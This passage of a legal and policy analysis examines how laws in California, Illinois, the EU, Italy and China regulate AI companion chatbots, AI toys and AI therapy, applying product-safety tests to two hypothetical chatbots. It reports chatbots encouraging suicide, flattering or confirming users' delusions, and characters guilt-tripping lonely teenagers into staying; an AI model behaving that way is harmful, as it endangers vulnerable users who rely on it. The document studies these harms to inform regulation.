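Newsom had been less willing to restrict apps. In October 2025 he vetoed AB 1064. According to the California Legislature's (2025) summary, the bill would have kept from children any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or violence, or of having sexual conversations. He objected that such broad restrictions might amount to a total ban on minors' use of these products. SB 867 is a total ban, but it covers a much smaller market.

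California did not have to satisfy the European conditions, and SB 867 would meet only some of them. Testers recorded what the toys said, so the danger is more than conjecture. But the legislature had no independent scientific assessment like the one the court expected in the Pfizer case. Allowing the sale of toys that passed a test might have been more proportionate, if a reliable test had been available. The bill is weakest on consistency, because a seven-year-old in California may not be sold a toy bear that runs on a chatbot but can talk to the same model on a parent's tablet.

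### Italy, the American states and China

In February 2023, more than three years before California acted against toys, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company behind the companion app Replika, to stop processing Italian users' personal data immediately. It relied on press reports, tests and user reviews, which indicated that Replika gave sexual replies to children and had no real age check. It also thought the app could increase the risks to emotionally fragile people.

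The authority did not need evidence of an injury, because the violation was unlawful use of personal data. It suspended the order in June 2023 on condition that Luka made changes, including adding age checks. In 2025 it fined the company €5 million for the original violations, found the newer age checks still inadequate, and opened another inquiry into how Luka trained its model.

In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. The law also bars therapists from letting AI make treatment decisions or talk to clients in a therapeutic role. Therapists may still use AI for administrative work and, with a client's consent, for tasks such as keeping records. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. Nevada had already barred companies from presenting an AI system as able to provide mental health care. Both laws remain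 in force.

Utah chose regulation in the same year. Mental health chatbots there must disclose that they are not human, and the companies that run them may not sell users' health data. A company gets some legal protection if it files a policy with the state on matters such as safety testing and the involvement of licensed therapists.

China's rules are broader and cover AI services that imitate human personality and offer emotional interaction. A December 2025 draft would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours, hand a conversation to a human when a user threatened suicide, and get a guardian's consent before offering children emotional companionship. It would also have required a safety assessment once a service reached 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The final measures, which took effect on 15 July 2026, bar providers from offering minors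 virtual partners or relatives.

| Measure | Planned end or review | Who has to produce more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| California's ban on chatbot toys | Ends on 1 January 2031 | Nobody |
| Italy's order against Replika | Suspended in 2023 once the company accepted conditions | The company, about its own compliance |
| Illinois's ban on AI therapy | None | Nobody |
| China's rules on human-like AI | None, although the rules are called interim | Providers, through safety assessments |

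### When a precautionary ban is worth its cost

The case for a precautionary ban can be written as a comparison. Let *p* be the probability that the product is dangerous, *H* the net harm it would do during the ban if it is dangerous, and *B* the net benefit it would bring in the same period if it is safe. A ban does more good than harm on average if

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

If *H* is nine times *B*, the ban is worthwhile once the probability of danger exceeds 10%. If the two are equal, the probability has to exceed 50%. Nobody knows these numbers for a chatbot toy, but the formula helps show what the two sides disagree about.

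Supporters of precaution mostly argue that *H* is large, because a death is permanent, while a company can put a safe toy back on sale in 2031. The argument is weaker for less severe harms. Paediatricians who supported SB 867 worry that children will become emotionally dependent on toys that imitate friendship, but nobody has followed such children long enough to learn whether the effect lasts. The argument was stronger for antibiotic resistance, because scientists already had good reason to think it would persist.

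A precautionary ban can also help when companies control the evidence. A toy company's servers may hold the only record of what its toys have said to children. If a regulator has to prove harm first, the company has little reason to study those records and may be better off not looking. A ban can give it a reason to look, but only if good evidence would get the product back on sale. Under SB 867, evidence of safety can't end the ban early unless the legislature changes the law.

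The main drawback of a ban is that people lose the product's benefits, and this loss differs greatly between the two American bans. At least one trial of a therapy chatbot has shown promising results in adults with symptoms of depression and anxiety. AI toys have no comparable evidence of benefit, and children who can't have them can still play with other toys. On present evidence, the precautionary case is therefore stronger for banning AI toys than for banning AI therapy for all adults.

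A ban can also push people towards something worse. In 1977 the Consumer Product Safety Commission acted against children's pyjamas treated with Tris, a flame retardant that caused cancer in animals. Some manufacturers switched to a closely related chemical, and within a year researchers reported that it too could cause genetic mutations.

Something similar may be happening in Illinois. Slingshot AI, whose mental health app Hull and colleagues studied, blocked new users there and told them that the law had banned apps like its own but not unregulated chatbots. The company was defending its business, but its complaint was reasonable, because a distressed person in Illinois can still open ChatGPT or a companion app, neither of which has to be marketed as therapy.

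For toys, the danger of substitution depends on the child's age. A four-year-old who doesn't get a talking bear will probably get an ordinary one, which is safer, but a 14-year-old may turn to a companion app, and those did badly in the Singapore tests. Manufacturers might also relabel their toys as gifts for people aged 16 and over, much as lawn darts were supposed to be for adults. The ban covers toys "marketed" to younger children regardless of the label, but California would have to prove that in each case.

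Opponents also fear that precautionary bans will stay in place after the reasons for them are gone. Once a product is off the market, few people have an interest in bringing it back, and an official who lifts a ban will get the blame if someone is hurt. California's fixed end date guards against this, but the ban will end in 2031 even if the toys are still dangerous, unless legislators vote to extend it.

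### Who gathers evidence during a pause

A temporary ban can produce evidence if the law requires someone to gather it, as happened with phthalates in the United States. In 2008 Congress temporarily banned DINP and two other phthalates from toys that children can put in their mouths. It also ordered the Consumer Product Safety Commission to appoint an independent scientific panel, and to decide after the panel reported whether to continue each ban. Congress had treated the three chemicals alike, but in 2014 the panel recommended making the ban on DINP permanent and lifting the other two. The Commission did both in a 2017 rule, years later than Congress had planned.

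SB 867 contains nothing of this kind. Its author and sponsor said the pause would give policymakers and experts time to develop safety standards, but the law does not require anyone to develop them. CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026) reproduces official estimates that enforcing the ban would cost the state's Department of Justice up to $850,000 a year, to pay for a lawyer, an investigator and two other staff. The estimates include no money for research.

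The closest requirement to collect data is in SB 243, which requires chatbot operators to start reporting their crisis referrals in July 2027. Those reports will contain almost no evidence about the banned toys. The companion bill that became Adam's Law included risk assessments and independent audits when the California Legislature described it in the spring, but anyone assessing the toys would again have to rely on evidence about apps.

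California's ban may make some evidence harder to get, because fewer children will have the toys. Research in other states may also be harder, because Amazon, Walmart and Macy's have stopped nationwide sales of new AI toys for children. The Reason Foundation predicted that in 2031 legislators would be no closer to a framework than they were in 2026. That prediction is too pessimistic if other governments or universities do the research, but California has not arranged for anyone to do it.

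If nobody does, *p* will be the same in 2030 as it was in 2026. Legislators will have to decide whether to extend the ban based on the same few toy tests and lawsuits about teenagers.

Legislators could still arrange for evidence to be gathered before the ban ends. SB 867 restricts making and selling the toys but not using them, so a university could buy some elsewhere and watch children play with them under supervision. The state could pay for such studies and appoint a panel to report by 2029, which would leave two years to write a standard. It could also allow a toy back on sale early if it passed independent tests and its maker gave researchers access to the conversation records, which would give manufacturers a commercial reason to produce the evidence.

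## The legal tests applied to two chatbots

Evidence about chatbots is spread across many products and several kinds of harm, so it is hard to see what a regulator could do about any one product. This section therefore applies the legal tests to two imaginary products. One is a general assistant that 100 million adults use for work, study and everyday questions, and sometimes to talk about their problems. It does not allow children. The other is a companion app on which 2 million teenagers talk to fictional characters.

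Suppose the evidence against both chatbots is the same. Three users of each product died by suicide last year, and full transcripts show that each user had described a plan and the chatbot had encouraged it. An independent laboratory then held 120 conversations with each product, using simulated users in crisis. In 30 of each product's 120 conversations, the chatbot encouraged suicide or helped with a plan. Nobody has compared either product's users with similar people who don't use it.

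At ordinary rates, about 14,000 of the assistant's users and 140 of the companion app's would die by suicide in a year even if neither product had any effect, so three deaths can't show whether either product raises the rate. The American tests below apply only if the Consumer Product Safety Act covers both products, which it probably does not.

### The duty to report

Both makers would have to report, probably as soon as a safety employee had read the first transcript. In one example from the CPSC's rules, a company advertises a garage exhaust fan that switches on when carbon monoxide reaches a dangerous level, but it doesn't. The fan is defective even if nobody knows why it fails, because people rely on it to remove the fumes. Similarly, a chatbot maker that promises to direct users in crisis to help would have to report a failure to do so, even if its engineers could not explain the reply.

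The agency gives firms 24 hours to report, and normally ten working days to investigate if they are unsure. When in doubt, firms should report.

The assistant's maker would not have to report every alarming conversation, even if it sees thousands a week, because the duty is to report the defect. One report could cover the defect, and later cases would add to the evidence. An app store that received a family's complaint might also have to pass it to the agency, although nobody has tested whether an app store counts as a retailer.

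The file lacks nothing that this test requires.

### The substantial product hazard

For a contested recall, the Commission's staff would have to prove that a defect exists and that it creates a substantial risk of injury. The transcripts prove that the failure happens in real use, and the laboratory results show that it was not a fluke. For simulated users like those in the test, the failure rate is roughly 17% to 33%, allowing for the margin of error.

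Neither maker could use the argument that excuses a sharp knife, because encouraging a suicidal person adds nothing to a chatbot's usefulness.

The number of people exposed is much larger for the assistant. If 0.15% of each product's users discussed suicidal plans in a given week, as OpenAI reported for ChatGPT, the numbers would be:

assistant: 100,000,000 × 0.15% = 150,000 people a week
companion app: 2,000,000 × 0.15% = 3,000 people a week

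The users' ages make the case against the companion app stronger, because a 14-year-old is less likely than an adult to recognise the danger.

The file closely resembles the one that failed against Leachco, which also contained three deaths and worrying laboratory tests. But the transcripts record the dangerous behaviour directly, while nobody had seen a baby slide into the position that the Commission's expert modelled. The Singapore tests also provide safer alternatives, which the Leachco case lacked. Judge Young would still have wanted to know which design feature contributed to the harm, and a good candidate would be that the character stays in role after a teenager describes a plan.

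The main missing evidence is a random sample of real conversations, which would show whether the failure is as common in ordinary use as in the laboratory. The Commission would probably win a case against the companion app. Its case against the assistant is less certain, and it would do best to ask the company to fix the crisis safeguards rather than withdraw the assistant.

### A federal rule

A rule would bind every maker, so test results from two products would not be enough. The Commission would also have to estimate how many injuries the rule would prevent and what it would cost.

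The required benefit could be quite small. Suppose that crisis tests before each release, and the repairs that follow, would cost the industry $65 million a year. American agencies commonly value the prevention of one death at about $13 million:

$65 million ÷ $13 million = 5 deaths prevented a year

A population study could not detect a benefit of that size, because the number of suicides among the assistant's users would typically vary by more than 100 a year through chance alone. A court that insisted on statistical proof from death records would therefore block even a rule that was worth its cost.

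The Commission would have to build its estimate from the conversations. The file contains no evidence on how often a harmful reply leads to an injury, and the courts struck down the foam ban and the first magnet rule over similar gaps. Courts might still uphold a narrow rule against helping with a suicide plan, but they would probably strike down a broad rule on emotional attachment or flattery for both products.

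### Serious risk in the EU

A national authority in the EU would first have to treat the chatbots as products. Suppose it did, and suppose each chatbot had the same number of users there. The European Commission's 2019 guidelines include a table that rates risk by the severity of an injury and its probability over the product's lifetime. For a fatal injury, the risk is "serious" above 1 in 10,000, "high" above 1 in 100,000 and "medium" above 1 in a million.

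If the companion app caused all three deaths, the known risk would be 1.5 deaths per million users, which is medium. For the assistant, it would be 0.03 per million, which is low. The companion app would have to cause more than 200 deaths, and the assistant more than 10,000, before the risk to the average user counted as serious in the table.

The result changes if the authority assesses people in crisis separately, as it reasonably could, since the guidelines tell assessors to consider vulnerable consumers. Suppose 5% of each product's users discuss suicide with it:

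companion app: 3 ÷ 100,000 = 1 in 33,000, a high risk
assistant: 3 ÷ 5,000,000 = 1 in 1.7 million, a low risk

Eight more deaths would make the companion app's risk serious. But an authority has to choose which group of people to calculate the risk for before it looks at the injuries, because almost any product looks dangerous if the calculation includes only the kind of people it has hurt.

The table is guidance, and the legal definition of a serious risk is more flexible. It covers any risk that calls for rapid intervention, even if the effects are not immediate. An authority could probably defend a finding that the companion app poses a serious risk, because it has young users and some deaths probably remain unknown. The same finding would be harder to defend for the assistant, but the authority could still order a correction without calling the risk serious.

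### A precautionary pause

The transcripts and tests meet the European requirement that a danger be more than conjecture. An authority would still need an independent scientific assessment, an account of what users would lose, and a reason why a milder measure would not be enough.

Pausing the whole assistant would almost certainly be disproportionate, because it would take a useful tool away from 100 million people when the maker could repair the crisis safeguards instead. A pause on open-ended role-play in the companion app is easier to defend, especially if the pause ended once the app passed independent tests and if the maker had to give researchers its records.

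In the United States, a pause would probably need a new law. The likely objection appears in Governor Newsom's veto of AB 1064, which the Senate Judiciary Committee quotes at length. He argued that teenagers need to learn how AI works and how to judge its output, and that they can't do so if the law keeps them away from it. That is a good argument for access to a general assistant, but it is less persuasive for a companion app, because teenagers can learn about AI without a chatbot that plays a romantic partner.

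| Test | What the file proves | What is missing | Assistant | Companion app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | A possible defect that could contribute to deaths | Nothing | Must report | Must report |
| Substantial product hazard | A dangerous failure, repeated in tests and real use | A random sample of real conversations; the design feature responsible | Uncertain; a repair is the most realistic remedy | Probably a hazard |
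| US rule | How the product could contribute to a death | How often a harmful reply leads to injury; costs; results for other makers | Broad rule fails; narrow rule might survive | Broad rule fails; narrow rule might survive |
| EU serious risk | Grave harm in foreseeable use | The probability of harm | Probably not serious | Probably serious, if the authority assesses users in crisis separately |
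| Precautionary pause | A danger that is more than conjecture | An independent scientific assessment; evidence of benefits | Disproportionate | Defensible if short and limited |

### What Adam's Law requires

California's Adam's Law regulates companion chatbots directly. It passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. The main duties begin on 1 July 2027.

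The law's central concept is "covered harm" caused by a child's use of a companion chatbot. The final text on GovBuddy defines this as reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm, severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm "to a reasonable child", a highly offensive intrusion on privacy, or unlawful discrimination. A child is anyone under 18.

Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator that allows child users must assess the chatbot's risks, summarise the results of any evaluation of each covered harm, and describe the methods used. If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify that choice. It must then take and document measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks it identified.

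The law sets no maximum failure rate. If the companion app's maker found harmful replies in 25% of its crisis tests, it would have to reduce that risk, but nobody could tell from the statute whether 5% would be low enough. The wording also appears to let a version already on the market in July 2027 remain available without a risk assessment until its next substantial modification.

Other duties would apply to that version immediately. The maker would need a crisis protocol and reasonable measures to stop the app from encouraging self-harm, simulating romantic interest in a child or discouraging breaks. By default, the app would have to turn off notifications and memory of earlier conversations (with some exceptions at 16 and over), and limit use to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent could change those settings.

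Independent audits of existing chatbots begin by 1 January 2029 and repeat every two years. A new chatbot launched after that date needs an audit first, and so does a substantial modification if the operator's own assessment shows it would increase the risk to children. The law has two versions of the audit section, depending on whether another bill, AB 1405, takes effect, but these dates are the same in both.

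Probably neither imaginary product would have to undergo an audit before 2032. Until then, the law exempts operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue. To reach that figure, the companion app's maker would need to earn $250 per user a year if it had no other business. The assistant's maker is exempt because it does not allow children to use the product.

Adam's Law would place few duties on the assistant's operator. The assistant is probably a companion chatbot, even though people use it mainly for other things, because California's definition depends on what a system can do. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the definition excludes systems that can't sustain a relationship over several interactions or can't engage users socially or emotionally. An assistant that remembers a user's troubles can do both. But an operator that bars children mainly has to check users' ages and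 publish how it does so. Padilla's office describes age checks as mandatory, but the final text lets operators apply the child protections to everyone instead.

The final text of the law does not include a general duty to make sure that a chatbot poses no unreasonable risk of covered harm to a minor, though some descriptions of the law mention one. The duty appears in the summaries of successive drafts on CalMatters (2026). LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) lists amendments on 17 and 28 August, so legislators probably added the duty on the first date and removed it on the second. A prosecutor must therefore identify a specific breach and cannot simply argue that the risk was unreasonable. The penalty for each breach is up to $5,000 per affected child if it was negligent, or up to $15,000 if it was intentional.

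### A "reasonable child" who is unusually vulnerable

The statute doesn't define a reasonable child. Suppose a 15-year-old with severe depression becomes delusional after a series of flattering replies that most teenagers would laugh at. The companion app's maker could argue that the replies would not have harmed a reasonable child, so its risk assessment did not have to consider that risk.

This argument would not work for suicide or self-harm, because the "reasonable child" condition applies only to psychological and emotional harm. Physical harm just has to be reasonably foreseeable, and it is foreseeable that a suicidal teenager would use a companion app.

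The condition matters more for psychosis, depression and dependence, but even there a company could not call every troubled teenager unusual. In a 2023 government survey, 20% of American high school students said they had seriously considered suicide in the previous year. An assessment based on a perfectly healthy child would leave out many of the app's likely users.

If a teenager really is unusual, personal injury law offers two models. Someone who negligently injures a person with a thin skull must normally pay for the whole injury, even if most people would have had only a bruise. For purely emotional harm, California courts have asked whether a reasonable person, "normally constituted", could have coped. American courts are more willing to protect an unusually sensitive person if the defendant knew about the sensitivity. A chatbot's maker may have a written record of the sensitivity,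 because the teenager may have told the chatbot about her illness weeks before.

Legislators weakened the case for protecting her when they shortened the rules on risk assessments. The June draft that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed would have required operators to consider children's known vulnerabilities and differences between age groups. The final law does not mention either.

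She might still be able to sue. A child can claim compensation for "actual harm" from a breach of the main protective duties, and that provision does not mention a reasonable child. Emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. The Assembly Judiciary Committee thought, in its analysis of a draft, that a worsened mental health condition might qualify.

### When psychological harm counts as an injury

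The file contains deaths, which count under any of these laws. But most people harmed by a chatbot will survive, and the laws differ in how they treat psychological injury.

| Law | Psychological harm it covers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| US Consumer Product Safety Act | Serious or frequent illness; the Act does not specify mental illness | Since 1972 |
| Adam's Law | Severe and reasonably foreseeable harm to a reasonable child | Main duties from 1 July 2027 |
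| EU AI Act, ban on exploiting vulnerabilities | Significant harm, including to psychological health | Since 2 February 2025; fines since 2 August 2025 |
| EU General Product Safety Regulation | Risks to health, including mental health | Since 13 December 2024 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Medically recognised damage to psychological health | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

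American product safety law probably covers severe psychiatric illness, although courts have rarely had to decide. The CPSC presumes that an injury is serious if it requires hospital treatment or keeps someone out of school or work for more than a day. It also expects firms to consider long-term effects. A psychotic episode would easily meet those thresholds if a court accepted it as an injury or illness, but loneliness or attachment to a chatbot probably would not.

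The EU's General Product Safety Regulation is more explicit about mental health. Its preamble adopts the World Health Organization's definition of health, which includes mental and social well-being. Under the preamble, authorities should also consider the risks that connected products pose to mental health, particularly children's. Courts use a preamble to interpret a law, but it creates no separate duty, so an authority would still have to show that the product was unsafe.

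### The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

The AI Act prohibits systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system also materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. An authority doesn't have to prove that the company intended this. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

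The companion app's users are vulnerable because of their age, but the file does not prove exploitation, since failing to recognise a crisis is different from taking advantage of it. An authority would have a better case if it found that characters made lonely teenagers feel guilty for leaving, as some apps in Julian De Freitas's study did, and that this kept them from sleeping or seeking help.

The ban fits the assistant's users less well. A long-term mental illness can count as a disability, but an adult in a sudden crisis after a divorce may not have any of the listed vulnerabilities. A separate ban on manipulative techniques is not limited to people with listed vulnerabilities, but it requires proof of manipulation or deception.

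### The Product Liability Directive

The new Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation without proving that the company was negligent. It covers software whether people install it or use it over the internet. According to the preamble, medically recognised psychological damage affects a person's general health and may require treatment.

The claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court must presume the product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, or if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. The court must also presume causation if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect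 or causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

A family with one of the transcripts would therefore have a much better chance than under ordinary rules of proof. The company could respond with evidence of earlier illness or other causes. A New York bill would go further for children. According to the Assembly Judiciary Committee, if a chatbot encouraged a child to do something self-destructive and the child did it, courts would presume that the chatbot caused the injury unless the company proved otherwise. The committee worried that this presumption might seem to favour one side.

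EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Products already on the market by then stay under the old rules, which do not mention software. The new rules would probably cover a chatbot launched in 2025 only if an update changed it enough to make it a new product.

### The objection that chatbot output is speech

If a court treats a chatbot's replies as protected speech, the government may need much stronger evidence to restrict them, and the file contains no studies. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state's studies showed a correlation with aggression but did not prove that the games caused it.

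The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection answers that a language model generates words one at a time and doesn't deliver a message that a person has chosen. It cites Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion, in a 2024 case about social media, that constitutional protection may weaken as software makes more decisions. But it also quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who points out that limits on AI speech can violate people's rights even if the AI has no rights. For example, an adult who asks a chatbot about suicide for a novel has an interest in reading the answer.

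A better approach is to regulate a chatbot's dangerous functions rather than the subjects it discusses. In the 2014 case of a man who had urged strangers online to kill themselves, Minnesota's Supreme Court held that the state could punish assisting a suicide, even through words, but not merely encouraging or advising it. On that reasoning, a rule against chatbots helping with a suicide plan would be much more likely to survive a court challenge than a ban on gloomy conversations.

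Parts of Adam's Law, such as the duty to prevent excessive praise or claims to be conscious, are more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge. The notices telling children that they are talking to an AI would probably survive one, because courts usually let governments require accurate and uncontroversial disclosures. Two California legislative committees give conflicting accounts of the most relevant recent ruling, NetChoice v. Bonta (2026), on the state's design code for children's online services. The Assembly Judiciary Committee says the courts blocked the code for regulating speech by its content. The Senate Judiciary Committee says parts of the code remain blocked, but the appeals court rejected a broad challenge on that ground.

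More rulings are likely. Meta, TikTok and Google have sued over a different California law, arguing that its ban on personalised feeds for children under 16 violates the First Amendment (Law360's *Meta, TikTok, Google Say Calif. Teen Feed Ban Is Censorship*). A company challenging Adam's Law could make a similar argument.

### The objection that every user gets a different product

A chatbot's replies depend on the user's words, the earlier conversation and chance. A maker could argue that three transcripts therefore describe three different products.

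But those users share the same model, instructions and crisis safeguards. Regulators judge a truck wheel by how often it fails, even though drivers also load and steer their trucks differently. In the Singapore tests, three Character.AI characters with very different personalities all did badly, which suggests that the platform was part of the problem.

The objection is stronger when users write their own characters or when the chatbot has months of memories about the user. An investigator should then test the same character with and without those memories. If only one customised character fails, the right remedy may be to remove that character and fix the tool used to create it.

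### The objection that updates replace the tested version

By the time a case reaches a judge, the company may have withdrawn the model in the transcripts. This is a serious problem for a recall, because an order to repair that model would then achieve nothing.

Updating the chatbot later is a poor defence to a charge of failing to report, because the charge depends on what the company knew at the time. It also doesn't prove that the danger has gone. The company should have to keep a working copy of the old version so that outsiders can run the same tests on both versions.

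Under the EU directive, a company can be liable for a defect that its own update introduced, or for failing to supply a necessary safety update. Adam's Law requires a new risk assessment only when a change "materially" affects how the chatbot functions or performs. A company could therefore make twenty small changes, none material by itself, and end up with a very different chatbot without having to do a new assessment. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each release with the last version that was assessed.

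### The objection that adults may accept the risk

Adults are allowed to take risks such as climbing mountains and drinking alcohol, and some would knowingly choose a warm chatbot that could make them dependent. A regulator should give that choice considerable weight when assessing the assistant, particularly if the only harm is that people spend more time on it than they would like.

But the choice has to be informed, and companies have published little about how often their chatbots fail people in crisis. Accepting a risk also doesn't mean accepting a defect. A skier accepts the risk of falling, but not bindings that fail to release. Someone who chose to confide in an assistant would still expect it not to encourage suicide, and might be least able to judge its replies when it did.

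People other than the user may also be hurt. Suzanne Adams had not accepted any risk, but her son killed her after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his delusions about her. The companion app's maker could hardly argue that its users accepted the risk, because they are 13 to 17 years old.

### What a software recall would involve

In December 2025, attorneys general from 42 states and territories asked AI companies to adopt well-documented recall procedures for chatbots that the companies could not stop from giving flattering or delusional replies. They also asked the companies to notify users who may have seen harmful replies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces the request.

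Companies already recall software. In 2024 Tandem Diabetes Care recalled a version of the iPhone app for its insulin pumps because a fault could drain the pump's battery. The FDA knew of 224 injuries and no deaths. Users kept their pumps and installed a newer version of the app. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because it made the model too agreeable. The Assembly Judiciary Committee mentions a report that the model had endorsed a user's decision to stop taking psychiatric medication.

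A recall of the assistant could mean restoring an earlier model for conversations about suicide while engineers repaired the current one. The companion app's maker could stop role-play whenever a user seemed to be in danger, or disable open-ended chat until the app passed an independent test. Refunds would matter little to users with free accounts.

An update reaches every user at once only if the company runs the chatbot on its own servers. It does not reach people who have downloaded the model and run it themselves. If another company has built the model into its own app, the recall would have to reach that company too.

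Sudden withdrawal could hurt some of the people the recall is meant to protect. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users protested at losing a model they had become attached to, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. Unless the danger is immediate, the companion app's maker should warn users before it closes a character. It should also let them keep their conversations and give them a way to reach a person who can help.
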